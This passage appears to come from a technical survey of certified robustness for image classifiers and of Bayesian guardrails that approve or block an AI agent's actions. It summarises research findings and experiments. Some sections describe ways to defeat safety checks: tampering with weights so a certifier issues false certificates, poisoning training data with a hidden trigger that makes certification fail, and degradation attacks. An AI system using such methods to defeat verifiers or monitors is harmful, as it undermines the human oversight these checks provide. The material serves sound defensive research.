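Networks that resist attacks without any certificate also lose accuracy, but much less. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this for 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same set of four attacks. Papers on robust models seldom report how an ordinary network of the same design would have done, so Bunzel looked up the ordinary scores. About half of the matches were proxies, which used the score of a related design. The following figures include only exact matches:

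| Test | Models | Mean accuracy cost | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points | 2.2 to 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points | 0.8 to 7.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points | 6.9 to 21.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | −0.4 to 20.5 |

These figures probably understate the accuracy loss somewhat. Some of the robust models had extra training data, and the ImageNet baselines used the original training recipes, which are weaker than later ones. This may be why one robust ImageNet model appears to beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points.

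On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certifiable network loses about 41 points of clean accuracy, roughly five times the mean loss from robustness alone. By that comparison, about four-fifths of the loss is due to the proof. Comparing the AD-CERT teacher and student, which share a design, gives a share nearer half. The estimates differ because the leaderboard contains many larger networks that gain more from adversarial training than the seven-layer teacher did.

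The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's collection has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255. If a perfect verifier confirmed every answer that survived the attacks, the loss in clean accuracy would fall from 41 points to about 2, and the total drop from 54 points to about 21. A stronger attack might show that the true robust accuracy is lower. Still, most of the clean accuracy lost at this radius appears to come from the need for a proof, as assumed in the argument from precedent. About 18 of the remaining 21 points come from pictures that the network labels correctly until someone attacks it.

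### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Robustness might have a price that no training method could avoid. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that it does for a task they constructed. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- one strong feature, which equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise
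- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. To maximize accuracy, a classifier should use this average and largely ignore the strong feature.

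Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Shifting all the weak features against the label moves their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and a classifier that relies on that average is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

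No classifier can combine the two results. In 100 unaltered examples, the strong feature is wrong in about five, and the weak features disagree with it there. To reach 99% accuracy, a classifier has to follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these cases. In 100 attacked examples, the features disagree in about 95, but now the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish these disagreements from the earlier ones, so it still follows the weak features in at least four-fifths of them and gets at most 19 answers correct.

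If the strong feature has reliability p, a classifier that errs on a fraction δ of unaltered examples has a robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, the limit is 19% for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy and 76% for one with 96%. This limit applies to every classifier, whatever the training method, the verifier or the amount of data. However, full robustness requires giving up only about five points of clean accuracy.

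Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. Adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it with the full training sets. Stronger attacks during training lowered it more.

### Are real pictures like that task?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that they are not. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each picture to the nearest training picture with a different label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest distances were:

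| Collection | Closest pair in the training set | Closest test and training picture | Usual radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Balls of radius ε around two images cannot overlap if the images are more than 2ε apart. Every distance in the table is more than 2ε once a handful of duplicates and very noisy images are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

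If any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, an accurate and robust classifier exists. It measures the distance from a picture to each class and chooses the nearest. A picture in class A is at distance 0 from A and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from A and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same. Each distance changes by no more than the picture does, so the classifier also has a Lipschitz certificate. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* argues on similar grounds that there is no fundamental trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

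In the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the classes overlap because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and normal distributions are unbounded. The attacker can also move the average example of one class to the average of the other. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, an attack at the usual radius covers about 15% of the distance between the closest pair of pictures with different labels.

The argument is weakest where it infers that classes are separated because collections of pictures from them are. In 3,072 dimensions, 50,000 pictures are so sparse that almost any two are far apart, whether or not their classes touch. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect robust accuracy on new pictures. Their classifier also needs the distance to every possible picture of a cat, which no one could compute without already having solved the problem.

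Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, start from the opposite assumption, that some pictures have no certain label. Their example is a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier when labels are uncertain. Requiring the same answer throughout a ball in effect blurs the classes into each other, which increases their overlap and so the error. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculate that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49%.

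A true limit of this kind would apply to every method, including a perfect verifier. But 67.49% looks too low. Zhang and Sun compare it with SABR's 62.84%, a score for a radius of 2/255. The AD-CERT teacher scored 72.41% under attack at that radius, and the most robust network in Bunzel's collection scored 75.28% at a radius four times as large. If 67.49% were the limit at 2/255, the attacks on the second network must have missed counterexamples for at least 8% of all test pictures. It seems more likely that the uncertainty of the labels was overestimated.

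The limits that come from uncertain labels also depend on requiring the label to hold at every point of the ball. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies a weaker requirement, that the label hold with high probability at a random point in the ball. Under this requirement, the lower bound on the error is the same as the bound for full robustness in a much smaller ball.

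People seem to show that vision can be both accurate and robust, and Prach and Lampert (2024) make this argument in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. Tsipras and colleagues had already countered that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use faint patterns that people ignore. If so, a robust network may have to give up the last few points of benchmark accuracy while still recognizing images as well as a person does. That would explain a loss of a few points, but not a loss of 40 points.

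### Learning to be robust takes more data

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, there may be too few examples to find it. Prach and Lampert constructed a family of tasks where this happens. Each example has many features that are randomly +1 or −1, and the label is some fixed but arbitrary function of them. One more feature gives the label directly, but its value is so small that a tiny change can erase it.

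An ordinary classifier can use the faint feature and be right every time. A robust one has to learn the arbitrary function, which requires training data that includes nearly every combination of the other features. For a training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, the construction uses 22 of these other features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Any learning method can only guess at the rest, so its average robust accuracy is below 51%, even though a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists. Each added feature doubles the number of examples required.

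CIFAR-10 also has faint but useful patterns. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which its pictures vary most, leaving only about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on this remainder still labelled about 85% of test pictures correctly. When they put back the 16 strongest directions, which restored most of the contrast, the ordinary network reached 86%. But on the same pictures, a Lipschitz network's certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 was only 35%, compared with 62% on complete pictures.

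The design of Lipschitz networks does not seem to limit their accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained one architecture with two settings of the same loss. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy, and the other gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. Lipschitz networks could also fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, with certificates, but did much worse on new images. Networks trained with interval training, by contrast, fit even their training images poorly.

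Adversarially trained networks have the same difficulty with new pictures. Yang and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 that resisted their attack on about 93% of its training pictures but only 44% of test pictures. For a related method, adding dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training to discourage memorising, raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and also slightly raised clean accuracy. At least part of the apparent trade-off therefore comes from how researchers train these networks.

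Prach and Lampert trained Lipschitz networks on fractions of CIFAR-10 while keeping the total computation the same. Each doubling of the training images added about five points of certified accuracy at 36/255. If that continued from 62%, reaching 96% would take about seven more doublings, or 6.4 million images. The true number is probably higher, since gains on MNIST shrank as accuracy neared the top. Generated images also seem to help less than real ones. Adding a million images amounts to more than four doublings, which should add about 22 points. The best Lipschitz network that Prach and Lampert cite used a million generated images and a more carefully designed training setup, but scored only about 16 points higher than theirs.

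Extra computation without extra data helped much less, and the gains faded. Larger networks may do better, as LipNeXt did on ImageNet. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks fell by about 13 points with each tenfold increase in model size. However, that rate is an average over random noise, masks and natural changes to pictures, so it is little evidence about the worst picture in a ball.

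The most discouraging forecast comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a scaling law for robustness in ℓ∞ balls. Prach and Lampert report their conclusion that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with the techniques of the time would take far more computation than training a large language model of that period. Better techniques or more data could make the forecast obsolete. A perfect verifier alone could not, because the difficulty is in training a robust network, before any verification begins.

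## What does a certificate give a user, and what if there is none?

The scores so far come from test pictures whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Someone who uses a classifier at work has a new picture and no known label to check the answer against. If a verifier runs on each new picture, only some answers will have a certificate. How much a certificate helps the user depends on which errors it rules out, and an uncertified answer is useful only if the system is allowed to give it.

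### What the certificate covers

A certified answer is stable throughout the ball, but it can still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with a classifier that gives every input the same label, with a fixed vote share of 75%. Randomised smoothing with σ = 0.5 would give it a certified radius of about 0.34 on every picture, but it would label only one in ten CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and a user could not tell which certificates to ignore.

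The ball may also be smaller than it sounds. In an ImageNet photograph, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows a change of one step out of 255 in at most 1,296 of the 150,528 colour values, fewer than 1%. Brightening the whole photograph by one step, which nobody would notice, moves it 388/255, almost eleven times the radius. The network may well give the brightened photograph the same label, but the certificate does not guarantee it. Cullen and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit this by using a different distance measure from the one the defender certified.

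Rotating or shifting a photograph changes many pixel values by large amounts, so it needs a separate certificate. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, built one for rotation and reached 30.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. Weather and poor equipment also take pictures out of the ball. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 images altered by 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, frost, blur and JPEG compression, at five strengths each. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) found that certified robustness degraded on such pictures.

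Training for robustness inside the ball can help or hurt outside it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that such training helped with many kinds of corruption, but that adversarial training made classifiers significantly worse under fog and altered contrast.

A ball can also be too large. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around any picture contains the same uniform grey square, so a classifier that was robust on every picture at that radius would have to give them all one label. In a milder form of the problem, the correct label changes inside a smaller ball, so a certificate for that ball guarantees that the network is wrong somewhere in it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies such cases and reports classifiers with a high "true" robust error when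 people judged the altered pictures.

### Does a certificate provide security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. A certified radius guarantees only that the model gives the same label to every picture within that distance of the input. Papers usually present it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example, but the input may already be one.

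A verifier can certify a wrong answer on an attacked picture, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose a network labels everything to the right of 0 "stop sign" and everything to the left "speed limit", and a photograph of a stop sign lies at 0.3. An attacker moves it by 0.5, to −0.2. A verifier can now certify the answer "speed limit" at any radius below 0.2, and the nearest picture with a different label is one the network labels correctly. Attacked pictures may tend to lie near a boundary and so get small radii, but Cullen and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees this.

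They add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend sharing certificates only with people who have trusted access to the model. They also worry that users who take the word "guarantee" literally may drop other precautions, which would make certification "security theater".

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certification on three grounds in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* First, they regard robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for a model in a security-critical role. Second, a limit on distance can be defined formally, which nobody can do for "looks the same to a person". Third, methods for other kinds of change often build on this distance-based approach, for instance by bounding the angle of a rotation.

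Their second argument is that certificates end the cycle in which stronger attacks defeat each new defence. If an attacker can move a picture by at most ε, and the verifier certifies the picture it receives at radius ε, then the original picture lies inside the certified ball, so the attack has not changed the network's label. This holds for every attack within that limit, including those not yet invented.

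The third argument, described earlier, is that when classes are separated, there is no fundamental trade-off among accuracy, robustness and certifiability. Mangal and colleagues concede that a function with all three properties may need a larger network than one that is only robust.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the stop-sign example, the attacker moved the picture by 0.5, further than any radius the verifier could certify, so the second argument does not apply. A certificate protects against attackers who stay within the radius, but it cannot show whether a particular attacker did. That protection is still an advantage over adversarial training alone. Cullen and colleagues answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by arguing that false confidence is likely to undo the benefit. They offer no measurements to support this prediction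 about how people behave.

### Faults in the certifier

Both sides assume that the verifier is sound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the published software for GloRo, the Lipschitz method with an "abstain" label. One was a bug that made the software miscalculate Lipschitz constants when a layer had very small weights. They exploited it by repeatedly halving the weights in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubling those in the last. These changes cancel out, so the network was as fragile as before, but the software computed constants that were far too small.

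At an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, the software reported a certified accuracy of 98.42%. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified digits, out of 10,000 in the test set. For comparison, *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021), which introduced GloRo, had reported 63% at this radius for a network trained to be robust.

The second flaw made the software certify, at any radius, every picture whose labels all had equal scores. Such a picture lies exactly on a boundary, where the smallest change can decide the label. The third was a rounding error that reduced some Lipschitz constants to zero, which makes the certified radius infinite. GloRo also had a design weakness. It estimates how much a layer stretches distances with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a radius that is too large.

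Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that approaches the value from above and calculates with exact fractions, and they proved its code correct with a program verifier. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) showed that even this certifier can issue false certificates, because the proof does not cover rounding inside the network.

Rounding errors had a negligible effect on three networks that nobody had tampered with. Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and a search among ordinary 8-bit images at the usual radii found none. Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger by adding huge constants that would cancel out in exact arithmetic. Murray altered a CIFAR-10 network this way and refuted 370 of its certificates, or 7.9%, although the network lost less than two points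 of accuracy.

Murray's remedy includes a proven limit on rounding error in the check. This lowered certified accuracy only slightly on most of the networks tested. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, but measurements made before deployment recovered most of it. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the program that applies it is unverified.

The worst of these failures needed tampered weights or specially constructed inputs, so they do not show that the published accuracy figures are wrong. They matter most to a user who downloads a model from a stranger. But Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic to save computation, so its Lipschitz constant is only as reliable as that arithmetic.

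### Answering anyway or withholding the answer

Few organisations seem to use certified classifiers. Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certified defences "are not widely adopted", even though developers were deploying models they knew were vulnerable. Two years later, Cullen and colleagues wrote that research projects on certification were still at low levels of technology readiness. The evidence therefore consists of benchmark scores, and there is little on what users lose in daily use when a certificate is missing. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz noted in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (2021) that earlier work had not been explicit about what a system should do when certification fails.

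A system can answer for every picture and attach a certificate when it has one, so users get the network's clean accuracy. If it instead withholds every uncertified answer, the share of pictures it answers correctly falls to the certified accuracy.

The ImageNet result that Hu and colleagues report for LipNeXt at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 shows how withholding uncertified answers affects users. Out of 100 photographs, a system that always answers gives them 57.0 correct labels, 19 fewer than the ordinary ResNet-50. A system that withholds uncertified answers gives them 41.2, about 35 fewer than the ResNet-50. Withholding, as guaranteed-safe AI would do, nearly doubles the loss even though the network is the same.

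Withholding also removes some wrong answers, which is part of its purpose. LipNeXt gets 43.0 of the 100 photographs wrong, but the two accuracies do not show how many of those mistakes are stable enough to certify. The number could be anything from none to all:

| Wrong answers certified | Answers given | Answers withheld | Share of given answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 100% |
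| 10 | 51.2 | 48.8 | 80% |
| 31.1 | 72.3 | 27.7 | 57% |
| 43.0 | 84.2 | 15.8 | 49% |

In the third row, the network certifies the same share of wrong answers as of correct ones, so the answers users see are no more reliable than before. The true share of wrong answers certified is probably lower, because a network that is wrong often has a close second choice and so a small margin. If a person had to review every withheld photograph, they could have as few as 16 in every 100 to check, or as many as 59. Anyone planning to use such a system would need to know what share of wrong answers it certifies, and a developer could easily publish this by counting certified mistakes on the test set.

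### GloRo's abstain label

GloRo builds the second policy into the network. Some withholding is unavoidable, because any classifier that uses more than one label has boundaries, and a picture close to a boundary cannot be robust. Leino and colleagues compute the score of the abstain label as

abstain score = the largest value, over all rival labels i, of [score of i + (Kᵢ + K_top)·ε]

Here K_top and Kᵢ limit how fast the scores of the leading label and of rival i can change as the picture changes. The formula covers the worst case within the ball, where the leading score falls and the rival's rises as much as these limits allow. If the abstain score is below the leading score, no rival can overtake the leading label within the ball, and the network gives its answer.

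Suppose a picture scores 2.0 for "cat" and 1.2 for "dog", its only serious rival, and both limits are 1. At ε = 0.25 the abstain score is 1.2 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.7, so the network answers "cat" with a certificate. At ε = 0.5 the abstain score is 2.2, which is higher than the score for "cat", so the network abstains. A tighter version of the formula uses a limit on how fast the difference between the two scores can change. A user who prefers the first policy can ignore the abstain score and use the highest-scoring label.

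Leino and colleagues also prove that if their classifier checks each picture at radius ε/2, no two pictures within ε of each other can get different labels unless one label is "abstain". Otherwise the point halfway between them would lie in both certified balls and need both labels. A network could meet this condition by abstaining on everything, so the guarantee is useful only together with the share of pictures that get a correct answer.

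An attacker can reduce that share. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino et al., 2022) showed that small changes can force such networks to reject pictures they would otherwise classify correctly. The changed picture needs its own certificate, which it can't get if the attacker has moved it too close to a decision boundary.

LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 and 68.6% at twice that radius. Together, these figures limit how many correct answers an attacker can block when a system withholds every answer it can't certify at 36/255. If the attacker changes a picture by up to 36/255, a picture that was certified at the double radius will still pass a Lipschitz check at 36/255. The 13.1 pictures in every 100 that are certified at 36/255 but not at twice that have no such protection, and the attacker may be able to make the system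 withhold its answer on any of them. The system is therefore guaranteed to give 81.7 correct answers per 100 when there is no attack, but only 68.6 under attack.

Attackers who can interfere with training can do more damage. Lorenz and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in networks by adding 1% manipulated examples to the training data. When the trigger appeared in a picture, certification usually failed, and the share of certifiable answers fell by up to 95 percentage points. The certificates remained sound, but the system had to send most of its work to whatever backup it had.

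## How would an action be certified against an uncertain world model?

Just as a robustness certificate covers every image within a fixed distance of a given image, a certificate for an action has to cover every plausible account of what the action would do. The developers must decide which accounts are plausible enough to include.

### The acceptance rule

A guaranteed-safe system would handle each decision in four steps:

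1. The AI proposes an action a.
2. The verifier computes an upper limit on the probability that a violates the safety specification. The limit has to hold for every model in the ambiguity set, the collection of world models that nobody has ruled out.
3. The verifier compares this limit with a tolerance δ, which people have set in advance.
4. If the limit is at most δ, the system carries out a. Otherwise it takes a fallback action, a default that people have already accepted as safe.

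Write P_M(harm | a) for the probability of harm that model M assigns to the action, where "harm" means any violation of the specification. The rule is then

accept a if the supremum of P_M(harm | a), over all M in the ambiguity set, is at most δ

For a finite set of models, the supremum is the largest value. If the verifier has to over-approximate what happens within each model, as it does inside a neural network, its upper bound will be higher than that value and it will reject more actions.

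The backup system needs its own justification. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the backup has a smaller safety specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. Monitors check during the drive whether the main model's assumptions still hold, and hand control to the backup when they do not.

The tolerance applies to each action separately, so the total risk grows with the number of actions. A system that takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of harm, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. To keep the total risk below 1%, the tolerance would have to be about 0.01% per action.

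### Choosing which models to keep

Suppose δ is 1% and three models remain. Each has a posterior probability, which is how likely it is to be correct given the data so far.

| Model | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| B | 0.04 | 0.5% | 0.020% |
| C | 0.01 | 30% | 0.300% |

The products add up to an average probability of harm of about 0.42%, so a system that used the average would act. The worst case is 30%, so a system that followed the acceptance rule with all three models would not act.

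As a middle course, developers can drop models whose posterior is too small compared with the largest. If the cut-off is 2% of the largest posterior, a model needs a posterior of at least 0.019 to stay. Model C is dropped, the worst remaining case is 0.5%, and the action passes. If the cut-off is 1%, the minimum is 0.0095, so model C stays and the action fails.

If the posterior probabilities are accurate, model C is correct in about 100 of every 10,000 decisions like this one. If the system acts in all 10,000, about 42 end in harm, including 30 of the 100 in which model C is correct. If it always falls back, it avoids those 42 harms but gives up 9,900 actions whose true probability of harm was within the tolerance.

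If the posterior is accurate, the average is the correct probability of harm given what the system knows, and the stricter rule only rejects more actions without any benefit. The worst case is therefore worth using only if we distrust the posterior or want the limit to hold in each situation and not just on average. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data equally well, where one unknown member has the right theory. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of the probability of harm can never be lower than the right one.

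### Guarantees from a Bayesian posterior

Bengio and colleagues ask how far such a committee can shrink as data come in. Their theorems assume that the system starts with a finite or countably infinite list of theories, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule. The true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero. Each theory must also assign a probability to harm, a yes-or-no event. Developers need a source of data that carries information about harm, but they do not have to write a definition of it. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of that source to future work.

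The first result assumes that observations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If all the theories make different predictions, the posterior of the true theory almost surely approaches 1. The system picks a "cautious" theory, the one with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. After enough observations, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

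The proof takes two steps. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

true posterior × cautious harm ≥ cautious posterior × cautious harm ≥ true posterior × true harm

The first inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the true one, and the second because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by the true theory's posterior gives the result.

In the three-model example, C has the largest product, so the estimate is 30% and the action fails. If more data reduced C's posterior below about 0.3%, A would have the largest product and the estimate would drop at once from 30% to 0.1%. The theorem proves that a safe number of observations exists but doesn't give the number, so nobody using the rule could tell whether they had reached it.

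The second set of results covers agents, whose data are not independent because their own actions affect what they see next. Here the true theory's posterior may never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far. For any chosen failure probability η, the posterior never drops below η times its prior, with probability at least 1 − η. This holds because the reciprocal of the posterior does not rise on average. Like the price of a share with no expected profit, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value.

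This gives a weak bound on harm:

true harm ≤ largest product of posterior and harm probability ÷ (η × prior of the true theory)

With η = 0.05 and a prior of 0.01, the divisor is 0.0005. The largest product in the example is 0.3%, so the bound on the probability of harm is 600%, which is vacuous. Even if a single theory had a posterior of 1, the probability of harm under that theory would have to be at most 1 in 200,000 for the action to pass at δ = 1%.

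A stronger bound uses only the theories that pass a cut-off. The system ranks theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than η times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − η. While it does, the true harm probability of any action the system considers is no higher than the highest one assigned to that action by a theory in the set.

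In the example, C has 1% of the combined posterior and B about 4%, so cut-offs of 1% and 2% give the same decisions as before. But neither cut-off gives a useful guarantee if the true theory's prior was 0.01. In that case, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.05%. A designer who doesn't know the true theory must also guess a lower limit for its prior. Adding more theories makes it more likely that the true one is on the list, but leaves each with a smaller prior. The cut-off then has to be lower, which keeps more far-fetched theories in the set and blocks more actions.

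### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues (final version published at a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI) tested these rules on a simulated bandit, a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten random features with values 0 or 1, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features are rewarded. Pulling an arm gives a reward equal to the number of rewarded features it has, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent initially treats all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updates their probabilities after every pull. It chooses arms at random but favours those with higher expected reward.

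The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, which ends the episode. The threshold is the average payout one would expect from the best of the ten arms. Harm therefore comes from success, as when profits conflict with safety. From these rules, one can calculate that the threshold is about 4.1 and that the typical arm pays 2.5. The risks are roughly as follows:

| Arm's average reward | Chance of explosion per pull | Chance within 25 pulls |
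|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 35% |
| 3 | 13% | 97% |
| 4 | 45% | almost 100% |

An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. Before each pull, a guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated chance of explosion exceeds a tolerance, and the episode ends if all arms are blocked. Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. One used the true list, which is normally hidden, one used the average over the posterior, and the other two used the theorems for independent and dependent data.

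The cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions when the tolerance was small, but many when it was 10%. This is because, as the table shows, a 10% tolerance permits arms with an average reward of 2, and pulling one of these for a whole episode sets off an explosion about a third of the time. Bengio and colleagues note that a risk of exactly 10% on every pull would make an explosion during the episode 93% likely.

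The averaging guardrail had no explosions at small tolerances. At larger ones it had many, and generally got less reward than the cheating guardrail. The results for the dependent-data guardrail depended strongly on α. With α close to 0, it kept many theories, and the most pessimistic one usually overestimated the risk. It therefore rejected almost every action, even at the larger tolerances, so both explosions and rewards were low. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. The extra risk raised the reward up to a point, but at a tolerance of 10% the early explosions eventually reduced the reward by more than the riskier actions increased it. Intermediate values of α gave results similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The independent-data guardrail, whose assumptions do not hold here, was about as cautious as the dependent-data one with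 a low α.

Each list in this experiment has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives a guarantee only if α is below 1/1,024, and 95% confidence requires α to be below about 1/20,000. Before the first pull, all lists are equally likely, so a cut-off of 0.1 would keep only ten of them, with about a 1% chance of including the right one. In the simplest published test of the idea, then, the settings with strong guarantees are among those that blocked nearly everything.

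Bengio and colleagues also let an agent pull arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, and compared the dependent-data estimates with the true risks. At larger values of α, the estimates were at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, the estimates at those values were usually too low. The high success rate came from the less dangerous arms, so a guardrail can look reliable on average and still fail on the more dangerous actions.

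### Agents that plan for the worst case

The same approach can be used to choose actions as well as approve them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, described an idealised agent that has no separate definition of harm. It ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. With the three models above, an agent with β = 0.98 would ignore model C, while one with β = 0.995 would take it into account.

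Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, which could be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior and computes how well the mentor would do in that world. If the mentor's value beats the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

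In the long run, the agent provably does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, the agent learns to prefer the first.

Their safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before and that the agent's models have enough computing power to recognise. The probability that the agent never causes this event for the first time, except when the mentor is choosing, is at least

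1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

Here w is the prior of the true model. The constant c compares this prior with that of a "twin" model, which makes the same predictions as the true model until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Data from before the event therefore can't distinguish the twin from the true model. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the set and makes any plan that triggers the event look worthless.

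With w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, setting β to 99.99% gives a guarantee of 90%, but setting it to 99% gives a lower limit of −900%, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent starts with more evidence for the true model.

The proof applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the theorem protects against catastrophes that nobody thought to describe, but the agent is equally reluctant to be the first to do something useful. Comparing the agent with its mentor may not reveal this loss, because it consists of improvements the mentor would never have tried. The performance results also hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter explain that no bound on total losses is possible in fully general environments, because some mistakes are irreversible. They give no practical algorithm for a powerful agent and cite a 2003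 experiment in which planning for the absolute worst case did more harm than good.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2026) studies a setting without a mentor. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to a fixed policy whose losses may be arbitrarily large. The reward from committing has a known upper limit and is Lipschitz in the input. The algorithm abstains outside a trusted region of inputs, and inside it commits unless the evidence already certifies harm. For independent inputs, its average loss per round relative to the best possible choices shrinks towards zero. Guaranteed-safe AI would instead abstain, even inside the trusted region, until the evidence certified safety.

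Safe policy improvement is closer to the acceptance rule. It keeps a set of models consistent with the data and accepts a change to the agent's behaviour only if the change is certified as an improvement under every model in the set. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, reports that these methods need extensive data and don't scale to general environments. Recent theorems extend them to deep learning, but don't provide practical algorithms for choosing actions with the learned world model.

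### What data can and cannot rule out

The acceptance rule can also produce a vacuous bound even when its arithmetic is sound. If just one surviving model predicts near-certain harm from every action, the verifier rejects them all, and would reject the fallback too if the fallback had to pass the same test. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories of this kind may fit any amount of data. They leave open how to limit the resulting loss of useful actions, but suggest that a mentor's demonstrations of harmless behaviour might help.

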